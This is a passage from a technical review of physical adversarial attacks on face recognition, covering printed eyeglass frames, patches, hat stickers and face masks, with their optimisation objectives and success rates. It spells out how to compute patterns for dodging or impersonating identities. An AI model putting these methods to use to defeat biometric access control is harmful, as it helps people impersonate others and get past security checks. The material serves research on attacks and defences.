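The pattern also has to work in more than one photograph. A perturbation computed for a single image may depend on the expression and pose in that image, so the team optimised one pattern over a whole set X of photographs of the wearer:

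$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{x \in X} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

As before, f is the network, t is the target identity and L is the loss. The 2016 paper defines L with a softmax function applied to the network's output, although it elsewhere describes that output as already being probabilities. Sharif's doctoral thesis, *Practical Inference-Time Attacks Against Machine-Learning Systems and a Defense Against Them* (2019), gives L in its usual form, as minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to t.

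Adding the same δ to different photographs would normally produce different colours, because the skin underneath differs. The procedure avoids this by first drawing frames in one solid colour, such as yellow, onto every photograph. δ is easiest to understand as the change from that colour, so it gives the same printed pattern for every photograph.

The next difficulty is fine detail. Cameras blur sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and a pattern that consists of such differences may vanish. The team therefore penalised total variation, which measures how much each pixel differs from the one below it and the one beside it:

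$$TV(\delta) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(\delta_{i,j} - \delta_{i+1,j})^2 + (\delta_{i,j} - \delta_{i,j+1})^2}$$

A square of 10 × 10 pixels, half of them black (0) and half white (1), has a total variation of 10 if the left half is black and the right half white, because only the ten pixels along the boundary contribute. If the same pixels form a chequerboard, most pixels contribute √2 and the total is about 133. Minimising this term pushes the attack towards larger patches of gradually changing colour. Natural images have such patches, so the team hoped this would also make the frames look less suspicious.

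Printers can't produce every colour that a screen can. For this the team introduced the non-printability score. For a pixel of colour p̂ it is

$$NPS(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|$$

where P is a set of printable colours. If p̂ matches one of them, that factor is zero and so is the whole product. The score of a pattern is the sum over its pixels. To obtain P, the team printed a palette that covered a fifth of the RGB colour space at even spacing and photographed it, which gave at least 10,000 distinct colours. They then reduced these to 30 representative ones to save computation.

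The non-printability score multiplies a colour's distances from 30 printable colours. Each colour channel runs from 0 to 1, so most of these distances are less than 1 and their product is tiny. A colour at a distance of 0.5 from all 30 would be a very poor match, yet it would score only about one billionth. By comparison, total variation for a busy pattern runs into the hundreds. Unless the team's code used a different scale, the non-printability score may have had very little influence on the result.

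Even printable colours can come out wrong, so the team recorded the colour the printer produced for each colour they requested, and called this map m. To print a colour p, they sent the printer the colour p̃ that minimised |p − m(p̃)|. This correction deals with the errors that remain after the non-printability score has moved the pattern towards colours the printer can produce.

The complete objective for impersonation is

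$$\min_{\delta} \left(\sum_{x \in X} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big)\right) + \kappa_1\, TV(\delta) + \kappa_2\, NPS(\delta)$$

with κ₁ = 0.15 and κ₂ = 0.25. The team found these weights effective but lacked the computing power to explore many others. With about 30 photographs, 300 steps took around 4.4 hours on a laptop.

The paper reports no experiment that removes one ingredient at a time, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Both penalties became common anyway. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) credits the 2016 paper with introducing them and notes that physical attacks now use total variation widely. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) uses both, but treats the non-printability score mainly as a restriction on colour rather than a source of strength. It leaves the interaction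 between the two terms to future work.

Some recent evidence suggests that limiting an attack to printable colours does not necessarily weaken it, at least on vehicles seen from the air. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals for vehicle roofs using only colours measured on their own printer. In digital tests, these colours made the decals more effective than an evenly spaced palette did against three of six image-segmentation networks, and less effective against the other three. The paper describes the 2016 score as relying on a fixed reference palette, which is mistaken, since Sharif's team printed and photographed theirs. The criticism fits later work better, because that work typically borrows a generic set of colours.

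### The attack on image files

The team needed networks trained to recognise their own faces, because a closed-set network misidentifies anyone it was not trained to recognise. They built two from the celebrity network by keeping its first 37 layers and training a new final stage on about 40 photographs per person. One network recognised ten people, five from the laboratory and five celebrities, with 97.43% accuracy. The other recognised 143 people, 140 celebrities and three of the researchers, with 96.75% accuracy.

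Before printing anything, they ran eight experiments on image files. Each attempt used three photographs of the attacker.

| Experiment | Area changed | Goal | People the network knows | Attackers | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole face | Dodging | 2,622 | 20 | 100% |
| 2 | Whole face | Impersonation | 2,622 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | Frames | Dodging | 2,622 | 20 | 100% |
| 4 | Frames | Dodging | 10 | 10 | 100% |
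| 5 | Frames | Dodging | 143 | 20 | 100% |
| 6 | Frames | Impersonation | 2,622 | 20 | 91.67% |
| 7 | Frames | Impersonation | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 8 | Frames | Impersonation | 143 | 20 | 100% |

Confining the attack to the frames made no difference to dodging and very little to impersonation. Only experiment 6 had failures, with 55 of 60 attempts succeeding (91.67%). The researchers suspect that with 2,622 identities, the regions the model assigns to other people often lie between the attacker's and the target's, so the attack has to cross several boundaries. The experiments show that a mask of this size is enough when the attacker controls the image file, but with nearly every success rate at 100%, they can't show whether altering the frames or the whole face gives the attacker more power.

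The team also ran two other digital tests. The first was a black-box impersonation attack on Face++, a commercial cloud service, which they trained on the same ten people. Face++ returned only its three most likely names with confidence scores, so the team could not compute a gradient. They instead used particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a set of candidate patterns (25 here) and repeatedly moves each one towards its own best version so far and the best version found across the whole set. The search had nothing to guide it when the target wasn't among the three names, so the team first tried to impersonate somebody who was, then restarted the search from the patterns that brought new names onto the list.

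All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries, depending on the pair. The lowest average, 25, equals the size of the starting set, which suggests that randomly coloured glasses were already enough for that pair. Random glasses also produced immediate dodging on several images, so the team concentrated on impersonation. They did not print any of these frames.

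The second test, also run only on image files, aimed to stop software from finding a face at all. It targeted the Viola-Jones detector, the most widely used at the time. The detector's code was open source, so this was a white-box attack. The detector puts each region of an image through a series of increasingly complex checks and discards the region as soon as it fails one, so the attack only had to make a face fail the first check. Changes to the face alone hid 19 of 20 faces, but the changes were noticeable, averaging 16.06 per pixel. After the team digitally added accessories, including glasses, a blond wig and a winter hat, the attack hid all 20 faces with an average change of 3.01.

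### Three people wearing the frames

Sharif, Bhagavatula and Bauer then wore the printed glasses themselves. Reiter lived too far away to take part. Each wearer sat for five sessions of 30 to 50 photographs. The first session, without the frames, supplied the images for computing the patterns, and both networks recognised all three people in every photograph from it. In the other four sessions, they wore a different pair of frames for each combination of attack (dodging or impersonation) and network. The team drew the impersonation targets at random.

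| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | Sharif (larger frames) | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
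| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked in at least 80% of photographs for every wearer and both networks. The average probability that the ten-person network assigned to Bauer's own identity fell from 1 to 0.01. Impersonation results varied far more, with four of the six attempts succeeding in more than 87% of photographs and the other two in about one in six. The researchers think that some targets are particularly hard for some people to imitate. However, they tested only one target per person and network, so they could not tell whether a poor result was due to a difficult target, an unsuitable wearer or an unlucky optimisation.

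Sharif's failure against the ten-person network is the most informative case. With frames of the normal size, he did not dodge recognition in any photograph. He was the only person in that network's training set who wore glasses, and the team conjecture that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. Enlarging his frames from about 6% of the image to 10% raised his dodging rate to 80% but made the frames more conspicuous. He also needed larger frames to impersonate Clive Owen.

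If the conjecture is right, it also affects the result above his in the table. Bhagavatula's target on that network was Sharif, so putting on any glasses would have brought her closer to being classified as him, which probably accounts for part of her 88%.

The team took the networks' reliable performance in the first session as evidence that a careless attempt would fail, but nobody wore glasses in that session. A better comparison would have been the same three people in frames with an ordinary pattern. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* reports a similar test on image files. When the group added harmless glasses to photographs, networks of the same design misidentified the wearer 7.81% of the time with ten identities and 26.87% with 143. They identified the wearer as a chosen target in less than 1% of cases. Ordinary glasses could therefore explain a modest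 part of the dodging results, but hardly any of the impersonations apart from Bhagavatula's of Sharif.

### Acceptance thresholds

The success rates so far take the identity with the highest probability as the network's answer, however low that probability was. An operator would normally also require the probability to exceed a threshold. On the ten-person network, a threshold of 0.85 eliminated false acceptances in the team's test data and still accepted 92.31% of genuine attempts. On the larger network, a threshold of 0.90 accepted 92.01% of genuine attempts and 0.4% of false ones. Raising the threshold until no false acceptances remained would have cut the genuine acceptance rate to 41.42%, which the team considered unusable.

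With these thresholds, Bauer's success rate as Milla Jovovich fell from 87.87% to 48.48% and the two weak impersonations fell to zero, while the impersonations of Malkovich and Daly stayed at 100%. *Accessorize to a Crime* suggests that a success rate of one in six could be enough to get past an access system that allows unlimited attempts. But a system with the recommended threshold would have accepted none of the photographs from the two weak impersonations.

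The threshold of 0.85 would probably have made dodging easier. The 80% success rate for Sharif's larger frames counts only photographs in which the system ranked someone else first, and the average probability it gave his own identity was 0.35, far below the threshold.

### Conditions of the test

The team tested the frames under favourable conditions. They photographed the wearers in a room without exterior windows, to avoid large changes in light. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, kept neutral expressions and moved their heads only slightly. The researchers consider this realistic for a system that controls access inside a building, but acknowledge that a street camera would be harder to fool, because the attacker controls neither the light nor the distance. They also computed the patterns from photographs taken in the same kind of session as the test photographs, so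 they did not test the attack in an unfamiliar setting.

The three wearers had designed the attack, trained both networks and knew their internals. Each percentage comes from a few dozen photographs of one person in one session. If a pattern works for that person in that room, it will tend to work in nearly all the photographs, so success in 40 photographs is much weaker evidence than success with 40 people would be.

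The team also wanted the frames to be inconspicuous, so that a bystander or a guard watching the camera feed would not suspect an attack. They believed the frames could pass unnoticed, but did not test this on onlookers in 2016. They acknowledged that only a study with human participants could establish it, and the group later ran one with a new generation of frames.

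## Patches, generated eyeglasses and what people notice, 2017 to 2019

The eyeglass frames of 2016 suited one wearer, one room and one distance from the camera. Over the next three years, researchers developed the use of large changes inside a small mask into a general method that works for new viewpoints, backgrounds and people. Much of this work began with photographs of ordinary objects, and other groups then adapted it to faces.

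### Optimising over many views

To make a perturbation survive a camera, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included the camera's effects in the optimisation. The attacker chooses a range T of transformations that could occur between the object and the network, such as rotation, a change of distance, dimmer light or camera noise. The attack then looks for the perturbation that works best on average over T:

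$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y' \mid t(x+\delta))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x+\delta),\, t(x))\big] < \epsilon$$

Here t is a transformation drawn at random from T, P(y′ | ·) is the probability that the network assigns to the target label y′, and d is the distance between two transformed images. The group named the method Expectation Over Transformation.

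The attack takes small gradient steps, as PGD does. At each step it draws a batch of transformations, applies each one to the current image and averages the resulting gradients. If brightening one pixel raises the target's log-probability by 0.2 in one view and lowers it by 0.3 in another, the average effect is −0.05, so the attack darkens the pixel. The averaging gives little weight to a pattern that works in only one position. The 2016 frames used a narrow version of the same idea, with only slight shifts and rotations.

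Athalye and colleagues measured the distance d after the transformation, because a viewer sees the object and not the image file. They used the LAB colour space, where equal distances look roughly equal to people. In practice, they replaced the fixed limit ε with a penalty proportional to the average distance. They did not confine the attack to a small mask, so it could recolour the object's entire surface.

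They first attacked 1,000 photographs, each with a random target label. Inception v3, the object-recognition network from the 2016 printing experiment, gave the target label under 96.4% of random transformations. For 200 pairings of a computer-modelled object with a target label, it did so under 83.4%, and the average colour change per pixel was about 100 times as large. The group found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

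They then 3D-printed two objects and photographed each one 100 times from different sides. The network labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and labelled it correctly in two. It labelled a baseball "espresso", the chosen target, in 59 photographs and labelled it correctly in ten. The printer's colours varied from one print to the next, so a fixed colour map like the one from 2016 would have been unreliable. The group included random colour errors in T instead.

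The turtle is a physical attack that isn't confined to a small mask. It worked because the attackers manufactured the whole object. People trying to fool face recognition can rarely do this, because the object is their own face.

### Patches with no limit on the change

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, applied this method to a sticker and dropped the requirement that the result resemble the original image. Their attack replaces part of the photograph outright:

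$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P(y' \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

A(p, x, l, t) is the photograph x after the attacker has transformed the patch p by t and pasted it at location l. The average now also covers photographs and locations, which makes the patch a universal perturbation that also works on photographs the attacker has never seen. Here ε is 255/255 and the mask M moves around the image.

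The group tested patches of various sizes on five object-recognition networks, with 400 photographs for each size. They also printed a patch designed to produce the label "toaster" and put it on a table beside a banana. One of the five networks labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the patch was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. The patch also had some effect on a phone app that the group had not designed it for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

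According to *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), these patches have to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of the tested conditions, even when the attacker knows the network. Brown and colleagues also made a disguised patch by penalising its distance from a tie-dye pattern and giving it the shape of a peace sign. It had to cover about 35% of the image for a similar result, although the awkward shape may account for some of the extra area.

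Karmon and colleagues showed that a much smaller patch is enough if it doesn't have to survive printing, scaling or rotation. Their patch measured 42 × 42 pixels in a 299 × 299 image, about 2% of the area, and sat in a corner where it was unlikely to cover the main object. In one version they kept pixel values within the valid range, and in another they let the values go outside it. No camera could record the second version, but it shows how much the valid range limits the attacker.

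When a patch was computed for one photograph and one position, moving it by a single pixel restored the original label. Training patches on 100 photographs at random positions solved this problem. The researchers made patches for 14 target labels and tested them on 100 new photographs.

| Attack | Area changed | Limit on the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, printed turtle | Whole surface | Penalty on visible colour difference | Target label in 82 of 100 photographs |
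| Brown and colleagues, plain patch | About 10% of the image | Pixel range only | Success in about 90% of tested conditions |
| Brown and colleagues, disguised patch | About 35% | Penalty on distance from a tie-dye pattern | Similar |
| Karmon and colleagues, valid pixel values | About 2% | Pixel range only | Target label in 74.1% of tests |
| Karmon and colleagues, unrestricted values | About 2% | None | Target label in 89% of tests |

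The rows for patches describe tests on image files. By the earlier break-even calculation, a patch covering 2% of the image allows about the same total change as noise of 2.5 steps out of 255 over the whole image, and a patch covering 10% corresponds to about 13 steps. This comparison is rough because a universal patch must work on many photographs, which is harder than computing noise for one.

The two groups disagree about why patches work. Brown and colleagues believe that a classifier which must give one label per image learns to label the most salient item, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by using the network's gradient to find which pixels to change to undo the error. The most active region overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of cases. However, a gradient measures the effect of slight further changes, not of removing the patch,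 so this result is only weak evidence against the salience account.

### Frames that imitate real designs

A face recognition system crops away most of the background, so a patch in the corner of a scene would never reach the network. The pattern has to be on or very near the face, where people look. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, by the team that made the 2016 frames, describes an attempt to make adversarial eyeglasses resemble real ones.

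They had no formula for "inconspicuous". Attempts with gradually adjusted solid colours and with symmetric or repetitive patterns had limited success, so they trained a network on examples of real frames. Their method, adversarial generative nets, builds on an existing technique that trains two networks together. A generator, G, turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator, D, estimates whether a picture is real or generated. Training makes D better at telling the two apart and G better at producing pictures that D classifies as real.

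The team added a third network, the face recogniser under attack, and kept its parameters fixed. Each update of G combines two gradients:

$$d = \kappa\, d_{\text{real}} + (1 - \kappa)\, d_{\text{fool}}$$

The first gradient makes the frames look more real to D, and the second makes the recogniser more likely to misidentify the wearer. The team scaled the two to the same length and set κ to 0.25, which gives misidentification three times the weight of realism. They stopped training early, because longer runs produced conspicuous frames.

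To get examples of real eyeglass designs, they collected 26,520 images through web searches, kept 8,340 that showed frames on a white background, and transferred the colours and textures onto one fixed shape. They also changed each colour to the nearest one their printer could produce, so the generator learned from printable designs.

The mask is still the outline of a pair of glasses, and ε is still 255/255. The discriminator also restricts how much the frames can differ from other eyeglass frames. An ordinary norm bound would instead restrict how much they differ from the bare face underneath, which is of little use when anyone can see the person is wearing glasses.

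### The generated frames in front of a camera

The team attacked four networks. Two used the 2016 design and two used OpenFace, a much smaller network. Each design had one version that recognised 10 people and one that recognised 143. Ordinary glasses had caused many errors in early tests, so the team added photographs with harmless generated glasses to the training data. Even then, harmless glasses made the networks misidentify the wearer in 3% to 22% of cases, depending on the network.

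On image files, the adversarial frames succeeded in every attempt to dodge recognition and in 88% to 100% of attempts at impersonation. A separate network trained to detect adversarial images did not reduce these rates.

For the physical test, Sharif, Bauer and Bhagavatula again wore the glasses themselves. They photographed each wearer 45 times with the head at different angles, and used markers on a 3D-printed frame to fit the pattern to each pose. For each attack they printed the best of 48 generated designs, filmed the wearer moving their head, and ran about 75 video frames through the network. They repeated the test with the 2016 method. The figures below average the team's results for the four networks.

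| Wearer | Dodging, 2016 method | Dodging, generated frames | Impersonation, 2016 method | Impersonation, generated frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | 9% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Bauer | 96% | 99% | 50% | 70% |
| Bhagavatula | 95% | 99% | 43% | 64% |
| All three | 67% | 97% | 31% | 68% |

Nearly all of the improvement in dodging comes from one wearer, Sharif. The other two wearers dodged recognition about equally well with either method. Sharif was also the wearer whose frames failed in 2016 until the team enlarged them, so the generated frames may mainly solve a problem specific to him.

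The 68% average for impersonation covers only 12 of the 22 targets the team tried. When an impersonation failed, the team picked another target at random, trying up to four for each attack. They describe no retries for the 2016 method. They attribute the failures mainly to eyeglass frames with pixels close to pure black or white, which the printer could not reproduce. Among the 12 targets counted, success ranged from 3% to 100% of video frames. In eight of the 12 attacks, more than 20% of the video frames passed the network's acceptance threshold.

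In a second experiment the wearers kept still while the team varied the light from about 110 lux, as in a dim corridor, to 850 lux, as in a bright shop. Dodging succeeded in 96% of frames and impersonation in 61%. The team had modelled how light changes the printed colours, and without this step Sharif's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%. The effect of head position depended on the network. With the 2016 design, turning the head ten degrees roughly halved the odds of success, but with OpenFace, tilting it ten degrees up or down roughly tripled them.

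### One set of frames for many people

The team also looked for universal frames. They grouped similar-looking people, trained one generator per group, and tested the frames on people left out of training. When they trained on 100 people and offered ten pairs of glasses, 92% of the remaining people could dodge the larger 2016-style network and 94% could dodge the larger OpenFace network. When they trained on only five people and offered five pairs, more than half could still dodge recognition.

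These figures are probably optimistic. A person counts as having dodged if any pair in the set works for them, and the team selected the best set of ten using the same test photographs they used to report the result. Only 43 people remained for testing, with one photograph each. The experiment also used only image files, so nobody wore the universal frames.

### Stickers on a hat, a forehead and a nose

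The eyeglass experiments used closed-set networks. In 2019, two groups with members at Huawei's research centre in Moscow attacked an open-set system, a public model trained with a method called ArcFace to produce feature vectors.

In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) put a rectangular colour sticker on the front of a hat. They simulated how the sticker bends around the hat and tilts, and varied the bend, angle and position slightly at each step of the attack. They penalised total variation, as the 2016 team did, but left out the non-printability score because it made no difference in their experiments.

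Ten people aged 5 to 36 took part, each with their own sticker, and every attack was an attempt at dodging. Success depends on the threshold an operator chooses, so the researchers measured cosine similarity instead of giving a success rate. They compared a plain photograph of each person with a photograph of that person in the hat, first without the sticker and then with it. The sticker usually lowered the similarity by more than 0.5. In nine of the ten cases the final value was 0.2 or less, well below 0.328, the loosest threshold they cite for this model. The two attacks with a smaller effect involved children under ten.

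The photograph with a bare hat is a useful control because it shows that the hat alone did not cause the drop. A hat with an ordinary coloured picture would have been a better control. Four of the ten people also posed with their heads at different angles and in different light. Similarity rose, but the attack still worked. Komkov and Petiushko caution that this test was very small. The stickers had a weaker effect on other face recognition models.

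In *On adversarial patches*, Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019) attempted impersonation with patches on large eyeglasses, the forehead and the nose. Pautov and Melnikov acted as the attackers. They wore a printed chessboard in each position so that software could work out how the surface curved, then computed a patch to fit. The patches were grey because printing and photographing distort colours.

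| Patch | Similarity to the wearer | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 to 0.70 | Below 0.30 |
| Eyeglasses, 5 photographs | 0.305 | 0.363 |
| Forehead, 3 photographs | 0.323 | 0.391 |

The nose patch failed in front of the camera, even after the researchers enlarged it. With the other two patches, the model computed a slightly higher similarity between the wearer and the target than between the wearer and their own identity. Whether this counts as impersonation depends on the threshold. Komkov and Petiushko give a range from 0.328, which accepts one in ten false matches, to 0.823, which accepts one in a thousand. At 0.328, the system would narrowly accept the wearer as the target. At any threshold above 0.391, it would on average match the wearer to neither person, so the attack would only be dodging.

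In both experiments, patches worked better when they were larger and closer to the eyes. When the researchers let the optimisation move the sticker in the hat attack, it always ended up at the lowest position allowed, just above the eyes. The finished stickers seemed to show raised eyebrows. The effect of position fits the earlier point that the share of the image under the mask matters less than how strongly the network responds to the part of the face it covers.

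### Small changes and visibility

It was doubtful from the start that a small norm would keep people from noticing the change, as it is meant to. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the ℓ∞ norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice, since what people see also depends on how many pixels change. Athalye and colleagues used a distance designed to match human colour vision, but reported that some of their perturbations were still noticeable.

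In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) searched for the closest pairs of images showing different handwritten digits. One pair, a 3 and a 7, differed in only 63 pixels, and the closest pair under the ℓ2 norm was a 4 and a 9. Under the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, such pairs were closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself, so a bound loose enough to admit the harmless noise would also let an attacker turn one digit into another. The ℓ∞ norm avoids this problem here because turning a 3 into a 7 requires some pixels to change completely from black to white.

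In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018), Sharif, Bauer and Reiter tested whether people see two images as alike when the norm of the difference between them is small. In online studies with handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, they altered images by less than the limits used in earlier papers. Participants often took the altered image for a different object or digit from the original, so a small norm is not sufficient for two images to look alike. It isn't necessary either, since moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values without any visible effect.

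These findings do not transfer directly to faces. The images were tiny, and a few strokes can turn one digit into another, whereas faint noise on a large portrait leaves the person recognisable. The findings do show that researchers have to check visibility with viewers. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) does this during the search for adversarial examples, using human judgements instead of a norm.

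### Small areas and suspicion

A pattern confined to a small mask can still be visible, but the case for eyeglasses assumes that onlookers will take it for an ordinary accessory. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* tested this on 301 people in the United States. The team told participants that it was developing an algorithm to design eyeglass patterns. Each participant saw 15 real designs and 15 adversarial ones in random order, and labelled each as real or generated by an algorithm.

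| Frames shown | Share marked as real |
|---|---|
| Real designs | 61% |
| Generated frames, for image files | 49% |
| Generated frames, for printing | 45% |
| Generated frames, for universal dodging | 38% |
| 2016 method, for printing | 34% |
| 2016 method, for image files | 31% |
| 2016 method, for image files, each change at most 0.47 of the pixel range | 30% |

All the frames had the same shape and covered the same area, but the share marked as real varied by a factor of two because their patterns differed. Tightening the size bound inside the mask did not help (last two rows). Imitating real designs helped considerably, though people still picked out the generated frames more often than the real ones.

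An attacker needs only one good design, so the best results matter more than the averages. Participants marked the most convincing 14% of the printable generated frames as real at least 60% of the time, matching the rate for the better half of the real designs.

The study measured whether frames looked designed by an algorithm, not whether a guard would stop the person wearing them. Participants knew that some of the frames were artificial, and looking for fakes probably made them more suspicious than a passer-by would be. But they saw flat pictures of frames without a face, which hid the paper edges and poor fit of a printed pattern on real glasses. The forehead patch that Pautov and colleagues used was 14 cm wide and 5 cm high, and would attract attention whatever was printed on it.

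Attackers may not mind being noticed. Brown and colleagues point out that many systems run without anyone checking each image, and that a person who sees a patch may take it for art. A thief can unlock a stolen phone with nobody else watching, but a guard at a staffed airport gate would probably ask a traveller to remove strange glasses.

### Norm bounds as a model of the attacker

If small norms do not match what people notice, and some attackers don't care about being noticed, it is unclear which attackers the small-norm setting describes. Justin Gilmer, who co-wrote the patch paper, took up this question with four colleagues in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They argued that work on defences had mostly studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern, and had not specified what real attackers can and cannot do. A real attacker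 can often submit an input that has no particular relation to an existing image. For instance, someone who wants to dodge a street camera can wear a scarf, and has no reason to stay within 8/255 of an earlier photograph.

Researchers kept using norms anyway. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes them as the de facto standard, used sometimes as a substitute for human perception and sometimes as an arbitrary limit on the attacker. The case for them is largely practical. Goodfellow notes that they are convenient to implement and to study mathematically. They also let researchers assume that an altered image keeps its correct label, without having a person check each one. Because a norm defines the permitted changes exactly, researchers can compare defences on equal terms and sometimes prove that no permitted change will succeed.

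There is also a good argument for using norm bounds as a minimum test when the attacker can edit the image file freely. Small changes are then among the attacker's options, so a system that fails when every pixel moves by 8/255 can hardly be safe. The argument is much weaker when the attacker wears glasses in front of a camera. Each standard setting allows attacks that the other excludes, so a system could fail the small-norm test and still recognise the wearer, or pass it and be fooled by the frames.

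## One formula for both kinds of attack, tested on the same systems, 2019 to 2021

Researchers have to run both kinds of attack on the same networks to learn whether a face recognition system that resists one also resists the other. Tong and colleagues did this in 2021 and described both kinds with one formula, which developed from earlier work by Wu and colleagues. Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik worked on both papers.

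### Adding the size bound to the mask

In 2019 Wu and colleagues formulated digital and physical attacks as separate problems, using a norm bound and no mask for digital attacks, and a mask and no norm bound for eyeglass frames and stickers.

They came close to combining the two in the attack they designed for their defence. This attack places a rectangle anywhere on the image and fills it with what they described as ℓ∞ noise with a high bound, such as ε = 255, which permits any pattern. In their face experiments they used 255/2. If the rectangle starts out mid-grey, as it does when they search for its position, this bound also permits any pattern, because each pixel can still reach black or white.

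Tong and colleagues combined the spatial mask M and the size bound ε in the joint formula introduced earlier. The size bound made no difference to their own masked attacks, but it is useful for attacks limited by both, such as one with a moderate ε inside an eyeglass mask. They did not test such attacks, but another group did in the same year.

### Five networks and four levels of knowledge

The tests covered five networks: VGGFace, FaceNet and three versions of ArcFace with 18, 50 and 101 layers. The open-set version of each network was a public model. Tong and colleagues made a closed-set version that recognised 100 people by adding a final layer to the public model and training it on 150 photographs per person.

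They ran four simulated attacks on each network, with the settings described earlier. One was PGD over the whole image (8/255, 40 steps), and the other three made large changes (255/255, 200 steps) only within eyeglass frames, stickers or a face mask.

The attacker had one of four levels of knowledge:

- With full knowledge, the attacker computed the gradient on the target network itself.
- An attacker who knew only the architecture trained the same kind of network on other photographs.
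- An attacker who knew only the training data used it to train the other four architectures, and attacked all four together.
- With zero knowledge, the attacker also attacked the other four architectures together, but trained them on other photographs.

"Zero knowledge" is a slight exaggeration for the closed-set tests. The other photographs showed the same 100 people, so the attacker knew whom the system could recognise.

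Each test used about 100 photographs, one per person, so one percentage point is about one photograph. A success rate of 81% has a margin of error of roughly eight points, and a difference between 3% and 4% could be due to chance.

### A face mask made of coloured squares

The face mask attack was new. A cloth mask is too coarse to hold detail the size of a pixel, so Tong and colleagues let the attacker choose only 128 colours, arranged in a grid 16 squares wide and 8 high. The attack turns this grid into a mask in three steps:

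1. It enlarges the grid to 160 × 80 pixels, so that each colour fills a square of 10 × 10 pixels.
2. It splits the rectangle down the middle and warps each half to follow the side of the face.
3. It adds the result to the photograph.

With T standing for the enlargement and warping, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(S(x + M\,T(\delta)),\, y\big)$$

Before warping, the rectangle covers about a quarter of the 224 × 224 image and contains 38,400 pixel values, but the attacker controls only 384 numbers (128 colours with three channels each).

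The first-order formula used earlier shows what the attacker gives up. Changing one colour changes 100 pixels at once, so the gradient for that colour is the sum of the gradients of its pixels. Leaving the warping aside, the largest first-order gain falls from

$$\epsilon \sum_i |g_i| \qquad\text{to}\qquad \epsilon \sum_{\text{squares}} \Big|\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{square}} g_i\Big|$$

If the attack would benefit from brightening half the pixels in a square and darkening the other half, their gradients largely cancel and the square contributes little. On a network the attacker knows, a coarse pattern therefore can't beat the best fine pattern in the same area, though it may do better on other networks or faces.

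### Dodging with full knowledge and with none

The table gives the success rates for dodging on the closed-set systems. The first figure in each cell is for an attacker with full knowledge and the second for one with zero knowledge.

| Network | PGD | Frames | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 94% / 40% | 99% / 23% | 98% / 5% | 100% / 26% |
| FaceNet | 100% / 83% | 100% / 13% | 100% / 1% | 100% / 30% |
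| ArcFace, 18 layers | 100% / 87% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 1% | 100% / 27% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 99% / 87% | 99% / 9% | 94% / 0% | 99% / 29% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 96% / 81% | 98% / 3% | 95% / 4% | 99% / 26% |

When the attacker had full knowledge of the system, every attack succeeded at least 94% of the time. In a later experiment under the same conditions, the lowest rate was 91%. These rates are too close to 100% to tell which kind of attack is stronger.

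Impersonation gives a better comparison. Tong and colleagues assigned each of the 100 people another person from the group as a target. When the attacker had full knowledge of the system, all four attacks still succeeded at least 95% of the time on VGGFace and FaceNet, but their success rates diverged on ArcFace.

| Impersonation, full knowledge | PGD | Frames | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
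| ArcFace, 18 layers | 100% | 89% | 94% | 77% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 87% | 67% | 58% | 60% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 96% | 58% | 50% | 73% |

PGD did best on all three, although it used only a fifth as many steps. By the earlier rough calculation, frames allow about the same total change to the image as noise at 8/255, and stickers allow about three times as much. Yet stickers did worst on the two deeper networks. Total change is evidently a poor guide to an attack's strength when the mask is on the cheeks and forehead.

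The gap between PGD and the masked attacks is much wider when the attacker has no knowledge of the target. On the 101-layer ArcFace, PGD let 81% of people dodge recognition, while the frames let 3% do so. Without that knowledge, impersonation succeeded 11% to 23% of the time with PGD and at most 2% of the time with any masked attack.

Knowing the architecture helped the masked attacks far more than knowing the training data. Stickers on FaceNet succeeded 92% of the time when the attacker knew the architecture, but only 1% when the attacker knew only the training data. The description of the closed-set training suggests that the attacker's copy started from the same public model as the target. If so, an attacker who knew the architecture also had most of the target's original parameters, which may explain part of the difference.

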